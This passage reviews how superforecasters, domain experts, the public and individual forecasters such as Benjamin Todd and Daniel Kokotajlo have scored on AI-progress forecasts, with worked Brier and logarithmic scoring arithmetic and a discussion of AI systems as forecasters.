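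The questions ranged from the risk of human extinction by 2100 to the price of hydrogen in 2024. There were 59 of them by one count and 172 by another, probably because many asked about several dates. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the results concern AI's performance on tests. Three are scores on sets of questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each result.

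| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these four results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but neither group thought any of them was more likely than not.

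### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

Both groups got the Olympiad badly wrong, but how much worse the superforecasters did depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier rule, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Under the logarithmic rule, the superforecasters score ln 0.023 = −3.77 and the experts score ln 0.086 = −2.45. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 under the Brier rule and −0.69 under the logarithmic rule.

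| Forecast | Brier score, given the gold medal | Logarithmic score, given the gold medal | Brier score if there had been none | Logarithmic score if there had been none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 | 0.0005 | −0.02 |
| Experts: 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 | 0.0074 | −0.09 |

The Brier scores make the two forecasts look about equally bad. The logarithmic scores differ by 1.32, the logarithm of 8.6 divided by 2.3, because the experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If you had thought beforehand that one of the two groups had the right probability, and that it was equally likely to be either, the gold medal would shift your odds to 3.7 to 1 in favor of the experts. You would still give the superforecasters about a one-in-five chance of having been right.

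If AI had not won gold, the superforecasters would have had the better score, but only by 0.007 under the Brier rule. They would need about 17 such wins to make up for the one loss, or about 20 under the logarithmic rule. A tournament with many unlikely events that don't happen gives cautious forecasters many chances for small wins.

### Why the groups tied

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between a median forecaster and one slightly above the median. The experts did have an advantage on AI, but it covered only a few of the 38 questions. Others were about topics such as biological and nuclear weapons, where knowledge of neural networks didn't help.

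The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

So the experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their optimism may come from the selection problem described earlier, in which people who think a technology will go far are more likely to work on it. The superforecasters seem to have been skeptical about technology in general, which helped their forecasts on hydrogen but hurt them on language models. Which group looks better therefore depends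 on whether the comparison uses the AI questions or the climate questions.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. So knowledge or practice helped a lot on the questions that could be checked, but participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the long-run risks.

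### Trend lines as a rival to judgment

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had also lost to rules like these.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives two reasons. First, many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and a rule that predicts no change gets all of these right. Second, other questions were about quantities that change slowly, so next year's value is close to this year's value plus the usual growth. People who adjust that estimate because of something they have read often make it worse.

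The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because forecasts that were too high offset others that were too low. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

People beat some mechanical rules at forecasting. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a comparison using 1,373 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website that gives more weight to users who have been right before. It compared Metaculus's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened. If the event happened s times in n tries, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for the next try, so an event that hasn't happened in eight years gets a 10% chance of happening in the ninth. Metaculus beat the rule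 by 1.25 points over all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the site may have asked harder questions about it.

For AI benchmarks, predicting no change is hopeless, because the scores keep rising. Extending the trend works much better, but someone has to choose which trend to extend. An example is the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, which LEAP's panel forecast in spring 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures it and calls it the "time horizon". If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

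H = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. On April 20, 2026, the horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the end of the year was 8.4 months away. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches 3.4 hours by then. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 6.4.

LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave median forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours, which imply a doubling about every seven months. Todd forecast six hours, which implies a doubling about every four months. All of them could have said they were following the trend. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR recorded a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

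The choice is hardest when the trend may have just changed. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. The XPT result is stronger evidence for extrapolation than examples like this, where the right trend is easy to pick in hindsight, because in the XPT a fixed rule competed on many kinds of questions. But a rule still depends partly on human judgment if a person has to choose the starting year and the scale.

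### LEAP's forecasts and the outcomes

LEAP puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Wave 2* (2025) included answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. For most quantities, participants give a low, a middle and a high estimate. They expect a quarter of outcomes to fall below the low estimate and a quarter above the high one, so if they are calibrated, about half will fall between the two.

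Murphy and colleagues report that the predictions of the four kinds of experts differed only slightly in the first three surveys, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. A policymaker would therefore have learned little by preferring computer scientists to economists. The public expected slower progress than the experts did on most questions.

Several of the forecasts can already be compared with events. One is about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days to solve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers another, about the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Most of the recent outcomes come from Todd.

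| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| METR time horizon (80% success) by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
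| Share of work done with the help of AI by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

The clearest miss was on the FrontierMath benchmark, where AI systems passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than three years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. The public's forecasts were even less accurate.

The programming forecast failed even sooner. The experts expected AI to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The experts' 14% meant about two problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so they were wrong by about three. The forecast was also too low by Todd's figure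 of 53% by the end of 2025, which may be higher because the benchmark's problems change over time.

The forecast of AI use at work may be better than it looks. The survey gave panelists a starting figure of 2% of work hours assisted by AI in November 2024. That figure came from an early version of a study, and a later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who forecast 4% was predicting that AI use would double in about a year. If the true starting point was 4.1%, and the 5.7% figure measures the same thing, AI use grew by about 40%. Panelists would then have overestimated growth but still forecast too low a level, because they started from the wrong number. The median expert forecast of 18% for 2030 has the same problem.

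Other forecasts of benchmark scores have been more accurate. The median forecasts for 2025 reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly close, except for one on cybersecurity that was 20 percentage points too low.

LEAP's newer surveys will be harder to score because many of their questions ask for one forecast if AI progress by 2030 is slow and another if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert in the ninth survey, from May and June 2026, expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if progress is slow, or $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI can publish the 2026 total long before anyone knows whether progress by 2030 was slow or rapid, and therefore which forecast to score. The tenth survey, described in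 the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, includes forecasts of a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases if progress is rapid.

Whether a forecast comes true can also depend on its wording. The median expert and the median superforecaster in the ninth survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.

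### Benjamin Todd's comparison

Todd's October 2026 comparison ranks groups by how much they underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that mostly only company leaders were too optimistic. He estimates that when those leaders promised something within six months, six to 18 months would have been a better forecast.

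The XPT supports his order for superforecasters and experts, since the superforecasters gave lower probabilities to all four AI results than the experts did. LEAP's early surveys also support it, but weakly. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, and that when they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

By spring 2026 the difference had almost disappeared. The superforecasters' median for METR's time horizon was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner, in 2047 rather than 2050, if it arrives this century. They had also changed their minds more than the experts or the public. In 2025 LEAP asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when LEAP repeated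 the question nine months later, the superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters are known for revising their views when the evidence changes, and they seem to have done so here. Todd's ranking describes their older forecasts better than their recent ones, and grouping them with the public is unfair.

Todd is also a little hard on the panel about METR's benchmark. He writes that most people expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026 and that it did so in April, but three hours was only the public's median forecast. The result METR added in May was still slightly below the medians of the experts and superforecasters, although AI had more than seven months left to pass them.

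LEAP's pages can't confirm what he says about company leaders, because the leaders' claims they use for comparison are predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come. Public statements are also easier to score generously than numbers, because the scorer decides which ones to count and what they meant. Still, some bold statements have done well. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

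Even a very aggressive forecast can be too low in places. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI advancing extremely fast and soon taking over its own development. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its authors meant the scenario as the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later than the scenario's.

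Todd, who joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, has also scored his own forecasts. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had passed that by the end of 2025. Two of the three successes, on METR's time horizon and on company revenue, are forecasts for the end of 2026, and he counted them before the results were in. He thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high. His count also leaves out the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. AI did so in September 2026, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86 on that question, slightly worse than the XPT experts' score on the Olympiad.

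None of this suggests that Todd was dishonest. A forecaster who reviews his own record has to decide which predictions count and which are on track, and some of those decisions will probably favor him. This is why tournaments have someone else make them.

### Jobs and economic growth

The forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities have mostly been right about its economic effects. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. In March 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while.

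An AI company's revenue can grow several times faster than expected and still be too small to show up in national statistics. OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' revenue forecast months early, but $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of US GDP, even if Americans had paid all of it.

How forecasters have scored also depends on what counts as an effect of AI. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from spending on things such as computers and data centers, which adds to GDP whether or not anyone does useful work with them. They also cite evidence that employers hired significantly fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI, although the overall effect on employment remained small.

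We shouldn't give forecasters too much credit for getting this right. Growth and employment rarely change dramatically within 18 months, so a person who knew nothing about AI could have made the same forecast by assuming no change. Some forecasters may also have been right about jobs for the wrong reason, such as expecting AI to still be bad at programming and mathematics. Someone who made that mistake has less reason to expect small effects in 2030 than someone who expected capable AI but slow adoption.

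LEAP's hiring forecasts extend this assumption to 2040. About 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies have a year of experience or less, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expects the share to stay close to 7% until 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But the share halved in a couple of years, so it could easily change again in the next fourteen.

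### What a few related questions can show

MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad look like four tests of a forecaster, but they are closer to one. When a company trains a better model, its scores tend to rise on all of them, so anyone who expected fast progress in general would have done well on all four. A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with each other, the questions contain about as much information as

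n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Nobody has measured r for these forecasts, but suppose it is 0.8. Then four questions are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.25. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, while a question about hydrogen prices or employment adds more because its answer depends on different things.

AI has advanced quickly in the last few years, so the people who expected the most progress scored well. Some of them understood what was driving it, and others are enthusiastic about every technology. Readers can't tell the two groups apart from their records on AI benchmarks alone, and both would do equally badly if progress stalled. This weakens any ranking based on those years, including Todd's.

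Even without this problem, one person usually has too few scored forecasts for anyone to judge their calibration. Todd counted three of his five outcomes within his range. If he used the middle 50% range that LEAP asks for, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get exactly three out of five about 31% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose ranges contain only 30% of outcomes would get that score 13% of the time. Todd's result is therefore only weak evidence that he is calibrated rather than overconfident.

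The AI Impacts surveys are the best example of how even a group with hundreds of members can look good by luck. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander graded their answers in 2023 and found that they had expected six milestones too early and six too late. They had predicted the right year for the essay. The only result outside their 90% confidence range was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had still not beaten the best human players.

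In 2022, AI Impacts asked the same questions of researchers chosen in the same way, only about 6% of whom had taken part before. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey, reached five milestones that the researchers had predicted were four to ten years away. They predicted 2027 for a poker milestone that AI had already reached in 2019.

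Alexander suspects that many researchers were giving a number of years that sounded reasonable. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks a few years away and moderately hard ones five to ten years away. This habit could explain how an excellent record was followed by a terrible one, since someone who always says "seven years" about essays would be exactly right if asked in 2016 and badly wrong if asked in 2022. The explanation fits only partly, because the typical forecast date was three years later in the second survey, and it would have been six years later if researchers had given the same number of years both times.

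The XPT's two groups, the researchers surveyed in 2022 and LEAP's panel are mostly different people, yet all four groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. This shared error is better evidence than anyone's rank. It is a reason to adjust forecasts of benchmark scores upward, though a weaker one now that forecasters have begun to do this themselves.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would multiply the odds favoring the experts by nine, while a no would raise the odds favoring the superforecasters by less than a tenth. Other questions concern labor force participation and the share of US GDP from software and information services, and someone who expects every benchmark score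 to rise sharply could still get these wrong.

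## How far a good track record carries over to other questions

No one has scored forecasts on most of what people want to know about AI. A reader who trusts a forecaster about 2050 because she was right about 2025 assumes that her skill carries over. The new question can differ from the old ones in its subject, how far ahead it looks, or how rare the event is. For a forecaster with a good record on benchmark scores, how Congress will regulate AI is a different subject, and benchmark scores in 2045 are further ahead. The chance that AI will bring down a major bank next month concerns a rarer event. A forecast about human extinction by 2100 differs from the scored ones in all three ways.

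### A change of subject

When superforecasters moved from geopolitics to AI, they at first expected too little progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters and AI experts forecast scores on benchmarks such as MATH. The scores turned out higher than almost anything the superforecasters had thought plausible. But the AI experts also underestimated the scores, so unfamiliarity with AI can't be the whole explanation.

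Daniel Kokotajlo's record is a test of the opposite case, whether accuracy about AI carries over to politics. In August 2021, over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how AI would develop year by year. He later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most of the outcomes reported here come from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which he went through the essay.

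| Year | What Kokotajlo predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2025 | Chatbots, then models that write "notes to self", then groups of AI agents | Correct, roughly on schedule |
| 2023 | AI revenue covers training costs of over $100 million | Correct |
| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | About right |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
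| 2024 | The US restricts chip exports to China | It did so in late 2022 |
| 2024 onward | AI propaganda surges | Much less than he expected |
| 2025 | AI masters Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | It did so in late 2022 |
| 2026 | The age of the AI assistant begins | Correct |
| 2026 | The internet has split into separate ideological systems | It hasn't |

Kokotajlo predicted most of the technical developments correctly by asking what engineers would do next with what they already had. Once a model predicts text well, engineers can train it to chat. They can then train it to write long notes to itself before answering, and after that they can set several models to review each other's work. He also extended the trend toward larger models.

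He also extended a trend in politics, but it reversed. In 2021 he thought many technology companies leaned left and moderated their sites accordingly. He expected them to use AI to do this more effectively, and their opponents to respond by building their own internet. Instead, he says, that kind of moderation became unfashionable, and some of the companies switched sides and supported Donald Trump. Extending trends worked better for AI development because companies still had their reasons for building bigger models, while their reasons for moderating as they had in 2021 went away.

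The pattern has exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted export controls, which are a geopolitical matter, though he dated them about a year and a half too late. He also correctly predicted that AI would not boost GDP growth by 2026. Some of his mistakes were technical. For example, he expected companies to train agents largely on games, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got everything right and then lists exceptions, but its author, Scott Alexander, was by then working with Kokotajlo on his next scenario.

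*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 more carefully and found 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct and 7 wrong. After skimming the predictions, but not counting, its author thought the technical ones had done better than those about society. The grading took about an hour, and several grades changed after a conversation with Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues. Getting 19 out of 35 fully right is still very good for such a detailed story, since each added detail is another chance to be wrong.

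In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues used the same method again. They described one period, asked what would most plausibly follow, and continued until the scenario reached AI systems far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, by early 2026, the quantities that could be measured had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

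Some of the scenario's numbers were close. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. In the scenario, one American company led its rivals by three to nine months, while the real lead was more like zero to two. An average of such different predictions depends heavily on how the grader groups them. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power.

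By November the group thought that AI progress might be ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at only 50%. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so it is too early to count this as a success for the scenario.

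Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues from both scenarios that such records will soon be less useful. Investors use "alpha" to mean an advantage over the market. Nardo thinks forecasters like Kokotajlo had an advantage because they took trends in AI capabilities seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Their record on politics, geopolitics and culture is worse. *AI 2027*, for instance, had China centralizing its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo expects these other subjects to matter more and more, because how AI goes may now depend on questions that forecasters can't answer by extrapolating trends, such as whether the US and China negotiate, how the public reacts to accidents and who influences Donald Trump.

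Nardo also argues that Kokotajlo's forecasts have become vaguer. The 2021 essay described one future five years away. *AI 2027* extended only two years ahead, took a team months to write, and came with wide ranges of dates and two endings. Nardo thinks this is because politics now matters more. The claim that the forecasts became vaguer seems the weakest part of the argument, because a single story without probabilities doesn't show more precise knowledge than a range of dates. Kokotajlo says the later scenario is harder because it covers more technological changes in a shorter time, including AI that takes over AI research.

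The rest of the argument is sound, but it is more a reason to consult different people than to give up on track records. If AI's effects increasingly depend on elections and diplomacy, a superforecaster's record on those subjects becomes more relevant and Kokotajlo's less so. Few people have good records on both AI and politics.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his first essay should move her toward believing his second. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. That seems right. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers went back to Kokotajlo's essay because it had come true. In any large group of forecasters, some of the best-looking records are partly luck. But luck alone would rarely produce the right sequence of four technologies in about the right years, so his record still gives some reason to trust his predictions about AI capabilities over the next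 few years.

### A longer horizon

Accuracy seems to fall as predictions look further ahead, even within Kokotajlo's essay. The grader found seven of nine predictions fully correct for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The samples are small, and the later predictions were also more ambitious. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* used larger collections of forecasts, including some from PredictionBook, and also found too many confounding factors for a confident conclusion. One difficulty is that people ask different questions about next month than about the next decade.

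*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the imperfect fit between excellent forecasters and long-term questions as one reason for caution. Part of a superforecaster's skill is revising forecasts as news arrives, but a reader who wants a forecast for 2100 today can't wait for those revisions. Sarma and colleagues propose scoring people on their predictions of AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, but say that extending such methods to long horizons is still an open problem.

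Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the median AI expert in the XPT gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants' accuracy on the questions that have resolved doesn't settle this eightfold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on several risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

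This result rules out the popular argument that the XPT's accurate forecasters thought the risk was low, or that they thought it was high. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a strong link between measured accuracy and views on risk would very likely have shown up.

A weak or moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed, though, because 38 questions give a poor measure of skill. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) finds that even 100 questions are too few to reliably show differences in long-term accuracy. In a tournament of 100 questions whose true probabilities are all 50%, a perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25. A worse forecaster who says 40% or 60% at random scores 0.26 on average, but beats the perfect forecaster about 14% of the time. If 20 people forecast this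 way, the chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster is about 95%.

Noise of this kind also shrinks correlations. If a fraction R of the variation in accuracy scores comes from skill and the rest from luck, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √R.

If R is 0.3 and the true correlation between skill and views on risk is 0.25, the measured correlation would be about 0.14, which isn't significant with 169 people. The XPT's 38 questions also covered different subjects. People who expected a lot from technology did better on AI and worse on hydrogen, so combining the questions could have hidden a link between views on AI risk and accuracy about AI.

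Such a correlation has a more basic limit, which is that it compares short-run accuracy with long-run opinions. Nobody can measure long-run accuracy yet. We'd expect a correlation near zero if short-run skill were useless for questions about 2100, but also if it were useful and skilled people had different evidence. The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will help a little, because the institute can then check whether the people who did well over two or three years also did well over eight.

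Tournament organizers can score forecasters without waiting for the outcome by rewarding them for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the XPT used it for its long-run questions, and in a study of Covid-19 policies it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. It works if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Both conditions are doubtful for questions about extinction. Forecasters have little evidence to find, and the medians from the first tournament are now public, so participants in a second could copy them.

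### Rarer events

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence that a forecaster will predict future milestones well. They deny that any record can show who is right about extinction, partly because a forecaster can be good at everyday questions and bad at judging rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. The first might have the better record on everyday questions and still overestimate rare dangers by a factor of 10,000.

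Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and states it. G knows it too, but says 1% whenever it is lower than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F and G give different forecasts on only one question in a hundred. They say we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance that F gets the better score with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

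The answer depends on F's average advantage per question, d, and on how much luck there is in the comparison. If V is the variance of the difference between their scores on a single question each, F has a 95% chance of being ahead after

N = 1.645² × V / d²

questions each, because 1.645 standard deviations is the one-sided 95% point of a bell curve.

To find d, we write ε for G's floor of 0.01. When the true probability p is below ε, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)). This averages about ε²/4, or 0.000025, over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree. Under the Brier score the advantage is (ε − p)², which averages ε³/3, or 0.00000033.

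The variation due to luck is much larger. F's logarithmic score averages −0.5 and the square of that score averages 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. His Brier score averages 1/6 and its square averages 1/15, so the variance is 0.039. Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast different sets of events, so luck affects their scores independently. Since G's scores vary almost exactly as much as F's, V is almost exactly twice F's variance under each scoring rule.

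| Scoring rule | Forecasts needed from each, different questions | Forecasts needed from each, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 2 billion | About 108,000 |
| Brier | About 1.9 trillion | About 81,000 |

The logarithmic figure is about twenty times higher than theirs because they kept only the powers of ε, which give 1/ε⁴ = 100 million and 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion, and dropped the constants. For the Brier score the constants multiply to about 2, so dropping them hardly matters, but for the logarithmic score they multiply to more than 20.

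Their assumption that F and G answer different questions matters much more. When F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, so the luck on those questions cancels out and only the rarer events add variance. V falls to about 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and 0.0000000033 for the Brier score, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. The true numbers are somewhat higher, because the bell curve is a rough approximation when only about five of the rare events would happen.

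Even 100,000 is more questions than necessary, because 99% of them give no information about F and G. A test limited to events with true probabilities below 1% would need a little over 1,000. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If 300 independent events each have a true chance of one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If a forecaster gave each event a 1% chance and was right, that result would occur only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that systematic overestimation of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable", although ordinary tournaments can't detect it because they don't include hundreds of questions about very unlikely events. Smaller probabilities need more questions. Rejecting a forecast of one in 10,000 in the same way would take about 30,000 events.

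They also suggest that the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% pushes forecasters to exaggerate, since someone unsure of the risk might prefer the high end of her range. But if she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or practically nothing, her best forecast under the logarithmic score is the average, 1%. That isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability that follows from what she believes.

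Even if someone wrote 1,000 questions about rare floods, bank failures and industrial accidents, and identified the people who estimate their probabilities well, those people might have no special skill at estimating the probability of extinction from AI. Insurers and engineers have long records of floods and accidents, but nobody has a record of superhuman AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe her. The rare-event test would show whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate small probabilities in general, which is useful to know about anyone who estimates the risk of extinction, but it can't show whether 1% is too high an estimate for extinction from AI.

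### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have track records but no credentials, so anyone who trusts their forecasts is relying on a good record on some questions carrying over to others. They can also answer far more questions than a person can, which could make the rare-event test practical for them. The best ones are more elaborate than plain chatbots. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyze the reasoning and produce a final probability.

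In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as good as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a result at least this unfavorable to it 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. As with the XPT correlations, failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. But Cassi's system also became the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

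Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench answered their questions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update, while the AI systems kept improving and answered newer questions. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. The institute adjusts statistically for the difference in questions but acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objection is serious because, as F and G show, it takes far more data to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

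Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. In an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in *The Copier Line* and found that none had beaten the market price after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So copying may explain much of the AI systems' success on market questions, but the superforecasters didn't clearly improve on the market either.

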